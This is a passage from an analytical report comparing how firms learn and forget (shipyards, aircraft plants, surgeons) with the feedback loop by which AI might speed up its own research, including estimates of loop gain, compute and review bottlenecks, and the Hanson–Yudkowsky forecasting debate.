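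Levitt and colleagues concluded that workers were an important channel for learning but did not retain most of the knowledge. This fits how the plant measured and improved its productivity. If a worker reports that a door seal keeps slipping and an engineer alters the clamp that holds it, the next person at that station benefits without hearing about the problem.

This is some evidence against the first claim, although it comes from a single plant. Experienced workers may have helped the second shift get started, in which case some of the know-how passed from person to person. An assembly line also splits the work into hundreds of small processes, and a firm can build the know-how for those into equipment, such as a clamp, more easily than the know-how for work that takes judgement.

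Surgery depends much more on one person's skill. *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2006) tests whether that skill carries over from one hospital to another. Many cardiac surgeons operate at several hospitals within a short period, so the same surgeon's results can be compared across hospitals. Surgeons had significantly lower patient mortality at a hospital when they had recently done more operations there, but more operations at other hospitals brought no significant improvement.

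A later study, *Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience*, covers 71 heart and chest surgeons who performed more than 6,500 procedures in the decade after a breakthrough operation came into use. Experience with the same procedure helped them more than experience with related ones, but less of its benefit carried over to other hospitals.

When a surgeon goes from one hospital to another across town, recent practice at the first seems to lose much of its value, even though the surgeon has forgotten nothing on the way. Presumably some of that value depends on a familiar team, its equipment and its routines. An exact copy of an AI worker could perform worse than the original for the same reason if it had different tools, records and colleagues. This obstacle is smaller for AI because a developer can also copy the tools and records, and the colleagues if they are AI systems, but it remains wherever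 the work involves people or physical equipment.

### How fast firms forget

American shipyards built thousands of Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo vessel, during the Second World War, and their records are the best-known test of whether organisations forget. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) found that know-how gained through production faded quickly, so cumulative output significantly overstated how much an organisation still had. They also found that yards that started later were more productive from the outset, but a yard already building ships did not appear to benefit from what other yards were learning.

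Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-examined the same episode using new data from the US National Archives, which were detailed enough to control for changes in the mix of ships. Without that control, a yard's switch to a more complicated vessel can look like forgetting, because each ship needs more labour. Thompson's estimated rates of forgetting were much smaller than the earlier ones, and "may well be zero".

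Second-hand accounts of the dispute can make it look more settled than it is. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, by kingcnut, quotes César Hidalgo, who gives the original estimate of know-how loss as 15 to 25 per cent a month and Thompson's as 3 to 6 per cent. Hidalgo infers that an idle shipyard would lose half its know-how in about a year. That is right at 6 per cent a month, but at 3 per cent it would take almost two years. Thompson's own summary also allows that there may have been no forgetting at all.

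C. Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) examines Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar airliner. The labour needed for each aircraft fell at first, but rose again after Lockheed cut production in the 1970s. Wright's formula cannot produce such a rise, because cumulative output never falls. Benkard attributed much of the pattern to forgetting. Lockheed had also introduced another version of the aircraft, and he found that experience with one version only partly carried over to the other.

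A rise in labour requirements after a slowdown may not mean that workers have forgotten anything, because slow production also disrupts a plant in ways that could raise costs without any loss of knowledge. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes how two economists, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, compared costs before and after a strike for both the MD-80 and the L-1011 airliners. They knew the MD-80 assembly line well from working on the aircraft's costs at its maker, McDonnell Douglas. Strikes are informative because workers lose practice, while the supervisors who replace them on the line keep theirs. A plant could therefore have many rusty workers even though its management still knew how to build the aircraft.

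Forgetting has at least two possible sources, since people can leave and those who stay can get out of practice. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, developed a way to separate the two and applied it to ambulance companies and their staff. They found evidence of organisational forgetting, caused partly by a sizeable decay in individual skill. A car plant can store much of its know-how in equipment, but a paramedic has to recognise a condition and treat it in person. So the first claim seems true of some kinds of work and largely false of others.

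### How forgetting creates a plateau

If forgetting does occur, it can stop improvement altogether. Let E be a plant's remaining stock of experience, measured in units of output, and let s be the share that survives each month. If the plant makes q units a month, then

next month's E = s × E + q

The stock of experience stops growing when the monthly loss equals the monthly gain, at E = q / (1 − s). If 95 per cent survives each month, the stock settles at 20 months of output. A plant that makes ten aeroplanes a month would have experience equivalent to about 92 aeroplanes after a year and 142 after two, but never more than 200.

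The next table applies this to a plant that makes ten aeroplanes a month, follows the earlier 80 per cent curve and needed 1,000 hours for its first aeroplane. The monthly survival rates range from the lowest estimate for the shipyards to 100 per cent (no forgetting).

| Survives each month | Left after a year without production | Where the stock settles | Labour per aeroplane at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
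| 75% | 3% | 4 months of output | 305 hours |
| 85% | 14% | 6.7 months | 259 hours |
| 95% | 54% | 20 months | 182 hours |
| 97% | 69% | 33 months | 154 hours |
| 100% | 100% | It keeps growing | Keeps falling |

An idle plant would keep 3 per cent of its know-how after a year at a monthly retention rate of 75 per cent, and 69 per cent at a rate of 97 per cent. For a plant that stays in production, the same difference in retention changes the final labour requirement only by a factor of two. Losing most of the experience therefore has a relatively small effect on the labour required, as it did in the earlier switch to a new model of aeroplane.

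A fixed workforce also reaches a plateau, even though its output rises as it learns. If the earlier plant has 1,000 hours of labour a week and keeps 95 per cent of its experience from month to month, labour settles at about 122 hours per aeroplane. The amount forgotten grows in proportion to the stock of experience, but output on an 80 per cent curve grows more slowly than that stock, so forgetting eventually offsets the experience gained from new production.

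If the plant lost none of its know-how, it would reach 62 hours after ten years and keep improving instead of reaching a plateau. Its improvement would still slow, as on an ordinary learning curve, with productivity rising by only 39 per cent in the second decade and 21 per cent in the third. The loop gain would be 0.32.

Thompson's result therefore supports the sceptics. If the shipyards forgot almost nothing, forgetting did not slow their improvement, and an AI developer would gain little from avoiding it. The first claim is more useful to critics of the comparison where forgetting is fast, but even there forgetting explains why firms stop improving but not why their improvement slows in the first place.

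### What exact copying adds

Anyone who has the file with a model's weights can exactly copy the know-how stored in them. That part of the know-how has a survival rate of 100 per cent, because none of it is lost through lack of practice or staff turnover. Each new copy is also as skilled as the first from the moment it starts, so the equivalent of recruitment is very fast.

Copying also lets an efficiency gain enlarge the research workforce, and this second effect matters more for the feedback loop. In Davidson and colleagues' model, an AI developer can run twice as many AI researchers once each needs half the computation. A firm that halves the time it takes to build an aeroplane doesn't end up with twice as many research engineers. If AI researchers do all the research and doubling their number doubles their output, φ is 1, compared with about 0.01 for Yudkowsky's small team.

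For progress to accelerate, the return to research must still exceed 1, and by more if the copies interfere with one another's work. If doubling the number of copies raises research effort by only 60 per cent, φ falls to about 0.68 and the return to research would have to exceed 1.47. A thousand copies also have the same blind spots, unlike a thousand people with different backgrounds.

Developers can also pool the experience of many copies of a model. During training, the copies usually process different data at the same time. Each copy calculates how its data should change the weights, and the training software combines the results into one update for every copy. Firms rarely pool experience in a similar way, and the shipyards seem to have learned little from one another after production began.

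If 100 plants on the same 80 per cent curve had each built 100 aeroplanes, each would need 227 hours of labour for the next one. If they pooled all their experience, each would have the benefit of 10,000 aeroplanes and would need only 52 hours. This more than fourfold gain in productivity overstates what pooling would achieve in practice, because plants that build the same thing learn many of the same lessons. The gain would also happen only once. If the plants kept to their old rate of production, their combined total would take as long to double as each separate total did, and each doubling would still cut labour per aeroplane by 20 per cent.

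AI systems pool experience much less well in deployment than in training. A model's weights typically stay fixed while people use it, so when one copy solves a difficult problem for a customer, the other copies don't benefit unless software saves a note they can consult or the developer trains on a record of the work. A deployed AI system can therefore retain less from its work than a shipyard does, even though its weights don't decay.

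In his essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that a company staffed entirely by AI systems would get its main advantages from copying, merging and scaling its workers, more than from how intelligent any one of them was. It could copy an outstanding engineer, including everything the engineer had learned on the job, or a whole team that works well together. An AI chief executive with enough computing power could follow every department's work in detail, which no human manager can do.

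The tyre-cord company would have benefited a lot from such abilities, since it could not reproduce its successful model line in its other plants. Copying whole teams would also solve part of the surgeons' problem, because familiar colleagues would come too. But Patel's company is a thought experiment, and most of its advantages would raise productivity only once. Even if they made an automated firm far stronger than its human competitors, its improvement could still slow. The exception is that the firm could run more researchers as they became more efficient, but this would keep raising productivity only if the return to research were high enough.

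### Workers whose brains stay the same

The second claim, that a firm's learning doesn't improve its workers' ability to learn, concerns the feedback loop more directly. Yudkowsky argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that the history of human progress provides little evidence about what happens when a mind can improve itself, because people could never reinvest their progress in larger or faster brains. Engineers who designed a faster chip had no faster brains when they designed the next one.

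The history of chips gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. Spread over about 20 doublings, each doubling took roughly 15 per cent more research effort than the one before. The researchers also had better computers each time, so the 15 per cent increase already includes the effect of any help those computers gave.

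If each doubling had also made the researchers think twice as fast, the next doubling would have taken 58 per cent as long, because it would have needed 1.15 times as much research from people working at twice the speed. If the first doubling took two years, the second would have taken 14 months and the third eight, with the intervals continuing to shorten after that. Progress would have accelerated very strongly despite the same falling returns that in reality required a growing workforce.

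This calculation is original to this report. It favors acceleration, because a chip with twice as many transistors does not run a mind twice as fast, and faster thinking would not have sped up chip factories or experiments. But it shows how an industry can have a good return to research without accelerating if its progress barely improves its researchers, as happened with chips, where φ was the missing part of the loop.

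A sceptic can reply that firms and societies did upgrade their workers. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but anyone who learned the method at school can do it on paper, and a computer does it at once. Writing gave people a much larger and more reliable memory. Students now learn in a year mathematics that took great mathematicians centuries to discover. Workers today have much the same brains as their ancestors but are far more capable in the ways that matter to an employer.

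That is a good reply to anyone who thinks human ability has stayed constant. It also strengthens the sceptical argument, because it means progress was already producing better researchers. If education and computers greatly increased people's ability to make further discoveries, and growth still did not become self-sustaining, that is evidence against an AI acceleration.

How far this goes depends on which parts of research the upgrades improved. A calculator is little help to someone who doesn't know what to calculate, which is the limit Yudkowsky saw in Engelbart's tools. If a tool makes a fifth of a researcher's work instantaneous, output can rise by at most 25 per cent, because the other four fifths still take as long as before.

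Education also improves the rest of the work, because people learn how to reason and how to choose a problem. But every new researcher has to start from almost nothing. Someone who studies until the age of 25 and retires at 65 has 40 years to contribute. If progress adds five years to the training needed, the working career shrinks by an eighth. Better teaching and specialisation can offset this, although specialists have to spend more time coordinating with one another.

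So the second claim is too strong, because firms have improved the effective ability of their workers, sometimes a great deal. But they haven't improved all the parts of the learner together and passed the result on to the next generation of workers at no cost. Their record is therefore evidence against an acceleration driven by better aids, but much weaker evidence about one driven by better researchers.

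### Replacing one AI with the next

An AI developer can replace its whole AI workforce with a better one as soon as a new model is ready. This would be close to the upgrade that human firms lacked, since the new model may be better at every part of the work, including learning. But if the new model has a different size or architecture, the developer usually cannot copy the old weights into it, so the new model has to learn most of the old one's know-how again.

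Weights preserve know-how perfectly only while the developer keeps the same model. Know-how passes to a successor through training, as it does between people, although far faster. The data and the training recipe carry over, so the developer can repeat the learning at a known cost. The successor can also learn from examples that the old model produces.

A developer can train an existing model further instead of starting again. This changes the old weights, so the model can lose old skills as it learns new material. Machine learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce it by mixing older material into the new training, but this takes more computation, and they still have to check which skills survived.

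The software around a model may also need work when the model is replaced. When Zhang and colleagues took coding software that had evolved with one model and ran it with another, most of the benefit disappeared on one of their two tests. Customers who have written instructions to suit an old model can run into the same problem. This resembles the surgeon's move to a new hospital, except that here the surgeon is replaced instead of the hospital.

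Testing matters more when all the workers are identical. Colleagues may notice and correct a new employee's dangerous misunderstanding, but if a developer replaces 10,000 copies of a model at once, any fault in the new model appears in all of them. A careful developer will therefore test each successor thoroughly before relying on it, and cannot assume that results from the previous model still apply.

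Suppose retraining and testing take a tenth of the computing power that a developer would otherwise spend on research until the next upgrade. A successor that makes research 30 per cent more productive is still worth having, because research output rises by 17 per cent (0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17). One that makes research 10 per cent more productive leaves the developer slightly worse off over that period (0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99). If improvements get smaller while replacement takes the same amount of computing power, the developer should wait longer between upgrades, much like the experienced firm in Jovanovic and Nyarko's model that keeps its old technology. The developer has less reason to wait if AI also reduces the computing power needed for retraining and testing.

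Some of the know-how needed to build a successor model is stored outside any model's weights, in the developer's code and experimental records and in the memories of staff who know why an earlier training run failed. Staff can forget what they know or take it to a competitor, so for now AI developers have some of the same difficulties in keeping know-how as a shipyard. As AI systems take over more of the research, more of this knowledge could end up in records that every copy of a model can read, but only if someone, human or AI, writes down the reasons for a decision as well as the result.

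## Limits that firms and AI developers share

An AI developer is a firm. It has a payroll, a limited budget for chips and managers who decide what to release, and it would still have them if AI systems did most of its research. Some causes of slow learning in firms could therefore apply to AI, however freely developers redesign and copy the learner. When AI gets better at research, progress would speed up by less than that improvement would suggest, because something else that research needs has not increased. In the factory equation, this weaker feedback is a fall in φ.

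### More researchers with the same compute

Suppose better AI gives a developer a hundred times as much research labour, but the developer has no more compute for testing ideas. How much faster research goes depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, so clever researchers can make up for scarce compute by choosing their experiments well. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and more of one is soon worth little without more of the other. A common formula for research effort F, with labour L and compute K counting equally at the start, is

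F = (½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of K × L. The table shows the factor by which research effort rises when labour grows and compute stays fixed.

| Growth in research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

If σ is 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double research effort. In all three cases, the first 1 per cent of extra labour raises effort by 0.5 per cent, so a developer who measured the feedback early on could not tell them apart. After a hundredfold increase in labour, another 1 per cent raises effort by 0.91 per cent if σ is 2, but by only 0.01 per cent if σ is 0.5.

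Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this to an explosion driven by better algorithms alone, with all compute held fixed. If σ is above 1, compute is not a lasting obstacle, and the outcome depends on whether AI research labour grows faster than ideas get harder to find. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort. Progress could then explode only if past discoveries made new ones so much easier that human researchers would have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

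Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded to prices. A company minimising the cost of a given amount of research will use more of whichever input becomes relatively cheaper. If σ is 2, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads to 2 per cent more compute per employee. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became far cheaper relative to labour. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are strong substitutes.

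The other version of the model counts experiments instead of raw compute. Tests on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one, so researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

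These two results have opposite implications for an explosion, and the data are too weak to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. That ratio comes from a single report about OpenAI in 2024. They used it to calculate how many large experiments each company could run, which is one of the two inputs in the second version, and they acknowledge that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. The estimate of σ would be biased if the true ratio changed over the decade, but not if it stayed constant at a different value from the one assumed.

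The more optimistic estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu used another method. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but 2.58 implies that labour and compute are substitutes, while 0.89 implies that they are complements. A better study would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. As a much cheaper start, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

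If large experiments prove essential, better algorithms won't remove the limit. An efficiency gain lets a developer do more with its experimental compute, but the next full-size model grows by the same proportion, so the developer can run no more experiments near that size than before. AI could weaken the limit by getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. A researcher who can rely on experiments a tenth of the size can run ten times as many. Such predictions would be hardest for discoveries whose benefits grow with scale, the kind that Gundlach and colleagues found most valuable.

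### Tasks that only people can do

Human labour can become the scarce input too. If AI can do 90 per cent of research tasks, the pace may depend on how fast people do the other 10 per cent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the most research that a fixed human staff could do with unlimited AI labour:

maximum research capacity = H / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

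H is the capacity of the human staff working without AI, and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. σ measures how easily progress on one research task can replace progress on another, and the formula applies when σ is below 1. If σ is close to zero, every task is needed in fixed proportion, and automating 90 per cent of tasks raises capacity at most tenfold. If σ is 0.5, the same automation raises it at most a hundredfold.

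| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum gain, σ near 0 | Maximum gain, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

This limit therefore weakens as AI improves. Increasing the share of tasks automated from 90 to 99 per cent raises the ceiling by at least as much as automating the first 90 per cent. But the remaining tasks are likely to be the hardest to automate, so the ceiling could stay where it is for a long time and then rise very quickly.

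The same thing can happen within the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training method with two necessary parts, of which AI can improve only one. If each part uses half of the compute, cutting one part's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Progress would speed up while AI removed the waste it could find, which could look like the beginning of an explosion, then stall until someone improved the other part.

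### Review and integration

Research also has to pass through an organisation before it improves anything. Someone has to check new code, combine it with everyone else's and deal with whatever it breaks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.

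The company reached its target after ten months. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase was a company-wide trend, and He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5. The pull requests also got larger, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

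Human reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, doubling the load on each. The share of requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from one fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review grew from about 19 to 84 per cent. After the target was announced, requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer than others to go from first human review to merging, even after He and colleagues adjusted for the size of the requests.

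Once code became easy to write, the bottleneck moved to the attention needed to review it. The company then relieved much of that bottleneck by automating review as well, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Sceptics who expect human review to hold AI progress to a human pace need to explain why an AI developer would not automate review too.

This may be because mistakes in AI research are harder to notice. Customers complain when support software breaks, whereas a small error in training code may only make the next model slightly worse than it could have been. He and colleagues also warn that counting reversed changes misses many defects and doesn't show whether the code has become harder to maintain. If the AI that reviews the code misses the same errors as the AI that wrote it, the company may not discover the harm from lighter review until much later.

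Evidence from AI developers is less detailed but similar. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for those that did was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, which suggests a few very active people account for it. Among contributors classed as fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, to below 30 per cent. Review therefore seems to be least common where work is most automated, although people already reviewed less of these contributors' work in early 2024.

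The study by He and colleagues also contains a learning curve. Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they first used AI and kept rising as they used it more. In the statistical model that controls most strictly for company-wide changes, output grows as accumulated AI use to the power 0.025, so doubling accumulated use is associated with less than 2 per cent more output. The slope is uncertain because productive developers also accumulate AI use faster. Still, the organisation took most of a year to get the full benefit of tools it already had, and most of the gain was in newer code. In repositories created before 2022, the effect was only about 12 per cent and not statistically significant. An AI developer with a large stock of old code could face the same limit, at least until AI can rewrite that code.

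### The time one cycle takes

Even with enough compute and no queue for review, an improvement takes time to feed back into research. In his Forethought paper, Ord uses "generation time" for the length of one cycle of improvement. A cycle in which AI rewrites the software around a model can take seconds. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

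Ord uses a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff to show why a minimum cycle time matters. If computers double in speed after two years, and AI researchers running on them then work twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Speed becomes infinite after four years, but only because the time per doubling shrinks towards zero. If every cycle takes at least, say, a month, only a finite number fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite throughout that period, however large the gains are.

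A minimum generation time therefore rules out an intelligence explosion in Cunningham and colleagues' strict sense, where capabilities become infinite in finite time, but not a self-sustaining acceleration. If each cycle brings a larger percentage gain than the one before, growth keeps speeding up even when every cycle takes the same time. Ord thinks it plausible that the percentage gain per cycle will stay about constant. Progress would then accelerate while AI shortened the cycle, continue at a fast but steady percentage rate once the cycle stopped shrinking, and finally level off.

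Suppose a cycle consists of three months of research and three months of training and testing, and improves capability by 50 per cent. With two cycles a year, capability grows by 125 per cent annually. If AI makes the research ten times faster but cannot shorten training and testing, a cycle takes 3.3 months and annual growth rises to about 340 per cent. Instant research would raise it only to about 400 per cent, so most of the possible acceleration comes from the first tenfold increase in research speed.

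Shorter loops help somewhat, but each covers only a small part of what makes AI better at research. Ord agrees with Zhang and colleagues that a fixed model limits how much an agent can improve by redesigning its own software. Developers could also shorten training runs as algorithms improve, though Ord doubts they could do so indefinitely.

Proving that growth cannot become infinite does not show that it would be manageable, because progress with a speed limit can still be very fast. If AI made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it further, the world would get a decade of progress every year, which Ord regards as dangerous in itself.

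### How much of each gain survives

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines delay and bottlenecks in one model. Its central quantity resembles the reproduction number of an infectious disease, which is the number of people whom each patient infects:

reproduction number = share of the gain that survives × potential gain in research productivity / rate at which progress gets harder

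The reproduction number is another form of the loop gain, with the same threshold of 1, but it separates what AI could contribute from what gets through the developer's testing, review and training. If the number would be 1.6 with no losses, and half of the potential gain fails to reach the next model, the actual number is 0.8. Burtsev notes that the share that gets through may fall as more work enters the pipeline, which would happen if reviewers became overloaded, as they did at the software company.

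Delay does not affect whether the reproduction number R exceeds 1, but it limits how quickly the effects grow. Burtsev shows that with a delay of τ years, the effects of a small improvement can grow at a rate of at most ln(R)/τ, however much research the developer does in the meantime. If the delay is six months, the effects can double in about ten months when R is 1.5, but they take at least 3.6 years to double when R is 1.1. A developer could therefore cross the threshold of R = 1 without anyone noticing for years.

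In one of Burtsev's simulations, R stays below 1, yet AI reaches an assumed level of superintelligence after 74 years instead of 96. In his most extreme simulation, it takes 5 years. These times have no value as forecasts, because he chose the parameters to illustrate different outcomes rather than estimating them. But feedback with R below 1 can still have a large cumulative effect, as it can in the steepest factory curves.

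Burtsev's model also gives a reason to doubt measurements of any single developer. Suppose each of three companies has a reproduction number of 0.5 from its own improvements and another 0.3 from each of the other two, through published research, departing staff or shared tools. No company could sustain an acceleration alone, but the three together have a reproduction number of 1.1. The wartime shipyards seem to have learned little from one another once they were building, so their individual learning curves probably missed less of this shared effect than a single AI developer's would.

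### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues used the three terms in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration to derive their threshold of 15 per cent more research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index and their estimate of 9 per cent.

1. The return to research is about 1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the research staff and the compute for experiments.
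2. The response of capabilities to efficiency is about 6.5. A tripling of efficiency is worth about 7 points on the index.
3. The response of research effort to capabilities is the least certain term. With the other two at these values, it would have to be at least 1 / 6.5, which is where the 15 per cent comes from.

The estimate of the third term compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that AI gave engineers no clear benefit when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded.

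Multiplying the three terms gives the loop gain. This step and the comparison that follows are this report's own arithmetic:

1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

(The rounded figures of 9 and 15 per cent give a loop gain of 0.6.) An ordinary plant with an 80 per cent learning curve and a fixed workforce has a loop gain of 0.32, so feedback turns an initial 1 per cent improvement into about 1.5 per cent in total. In AI research, on these figures, feedback would turn the same improvement into about 2.3 per cent. Neither feedback loop is self-sustaining, though the one in AI research is considerably closer.

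AI research comes out ahead entirely because its return to research is higher, at 1 compared with 0.32 for the plant. The feedback from capability to effort is actually weaker for AI, at 0.56 compared with 1 for a plant whose workers spend all their time building. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the return to AI research from years when people did nearly all the research. The comparison is also loose, because building another aeroplane and running another experiment are different kinds of experience.

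The estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Loop gain |
|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' figures | 0.56 |
| AI makes engineers 2 times as productive | 0.28 |
| AI makes engineers 1.4 times as productive | 0.14 |
| Staff account for only a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.18 |
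| Half of the fourfold gain came in the last 4 of the 16 points | 1.13 for those points |

The fourfold figure is the weakest input. It comes from engineers' estimates of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. They also cite a METR survey of technical workers that found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Either figure would put the loop gain of AI research below that of the ordinary plant. The fourfold figure also comes from a document about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the productivity gain may not correspond to the 16 points.

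Even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the effect on research as a whole, because research also needs compute. In one estimate, salaries were around a third of the cost of training models. If staff contribute a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises the total only 1.6-fold.

Other errors could mean that the true gain is larger. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on what researchers count, and the highest would put the loop gain above the threshold of 1. An average over 16 points would also hide the recent strengthening that Cunningham and colleagues suspect. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the loop gain is already above 1.

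Most of the developers' other metrics have risen, but none of them measures loop gain. Cunningham and colleagues report that the code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, just as cumulative output is in a factory, and choosing well between options is only one part of research.

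OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable for research. But the share measures effort, so its growth could also mean that the return to research is falling. If research effort is now growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency is still only tripling, the return is about 0.7 and the loop gain about 0.38.

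Even a better estimate of today's loop gain would not show how far AI self-improvement can go. Ord points out in a Forethought paper that returns measured over a limited range cannot confirm or rule out an explosion, because returns may change beyond that range. The loop gain could rise as AI takes over more of the tasks people still do, then fall once large experiments become the scarce input. To detect either change, developers would have to repeat the measurement with each new model and track how long the next one takes to arrive.

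## How much bounded firm learning counts against an explosion

Direct estimates of AI's loop gain run from well below 1 to slightly above it, depending on the assumptions. This uncertainty makes a long record of similar cases an appealing alternative, and firms provide one. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed in 2008 about how far to trust such records, and their dispute shows the uses and limits of firms' history in forecasting AI.

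### Hammers, hemlock and inflation

Hanson set out his method in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*. An abstraction keeps some features and ignores the rest. We need little more than a hammer's length and head weight to work out how hard it hits, but we need its colour and texture to judge it as a wall decoration. So a comparison is good or bad only for a particular purpose. Hanson recommended predicting machine minds with the concepts economists use to study innovation and growth, because thousands of researchers had tried them on other systems over several decades. New theories are easy to invent, and he thought people should test them where data are plentiful before applying them to something as unfamiliar as advanced AI.

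Yudkowsky replied in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that we can predict hemlock will kill Socrates by noticing that it has killed other people, or by knowing enough biochemistry to see that it will stop his nerves from controlling his muscles. Only the biochemistry would help with a creature that had never drunk hemlock before. Yudkowsky also thought that putting human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI in one category came close to assuming Hanson's conclusion. Hanson answered that the category wasn't arbitrary, because Yudkowsky's own scenario involved a sudden speedup caused by stronger feedback, and growth economists had long studied systems like that.

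In 2013, Yudkowsky described the dispute as a conflict between the outside view and the Lucas critique. Someone who takes the outside view predicts from a reference class and ignores the details of the new case. This works well for tasks like Christmas shopping, because one Christmas is much like the next.

The economist Robert Lucas argued that a past regularity can fail when its causes change, a point known as the Lucas critique. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship called the Phillips curve. Governments therefore seemed able to get more jobs by accepting more inflation. But the data came from a period when the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was trying to moderate inflation, and people expected it to keep doing so. Suppose workers agree to a 2 per cent pay rise because they expect prices to rise by 2 per cent, and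 prices then rise by 5 per cent. Labour is now cheaper relative to what firms sell, so firms hire more people. At the next pay talks, workers expect 5 per cent inflation and ask for a 5 per cent rise. The extra jobs disappear and the inflation remains. In the 1970s, the United States had high inflation and high unemployment together.

Learning curves are open to the same criticism. Researchers measured them in plants where the workers' brains stayed the same and where higher productivity did not bring better engineers. If AI changes both conditions, a typical b of 0.32 may no longer apply. Yudkowsky's rule of thumb is that the outside view gets less reliable when the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from one another. Shipyards, hospitals and tyre-cord factories differ in many ways, but they all employ people, so an AI developer whose researchers are AI systems is outside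 that range.

The critique gives a reason to expect the curve to change, but not to expect it to get steeper. It applies equally to people who extrapolate acceleration. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) cites a 1960 model in which the world's population would reach infinity by 2026 if its growth kept accelerating as it had until then. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The conditions behind recent AI progress may end, as those behind the earlier population growth did.

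The outside view also doesn't determine which cases to use. Yudkowsky noted that the futurist Ray Kurzweil started from steady improvement in computer chips, while Hanson started from the few times growth had suddenly become much faster. A participant in an online discussion used past beliefs that a new world was coming, all of which had been wrong. These reference classes give very different forecasts, and firms give another. Choosing between them requires a way to judge how much each record should count.

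### How surprising bounded firms are

Evidence counts against a hypothesis only to the extent that the evidence would be unlikely if the hypothesis were true. Bounded learning in firms is therefore strong evidence against an intelligence explosion only if we would have expected some firm to improve explosively in a world where AI can do so.

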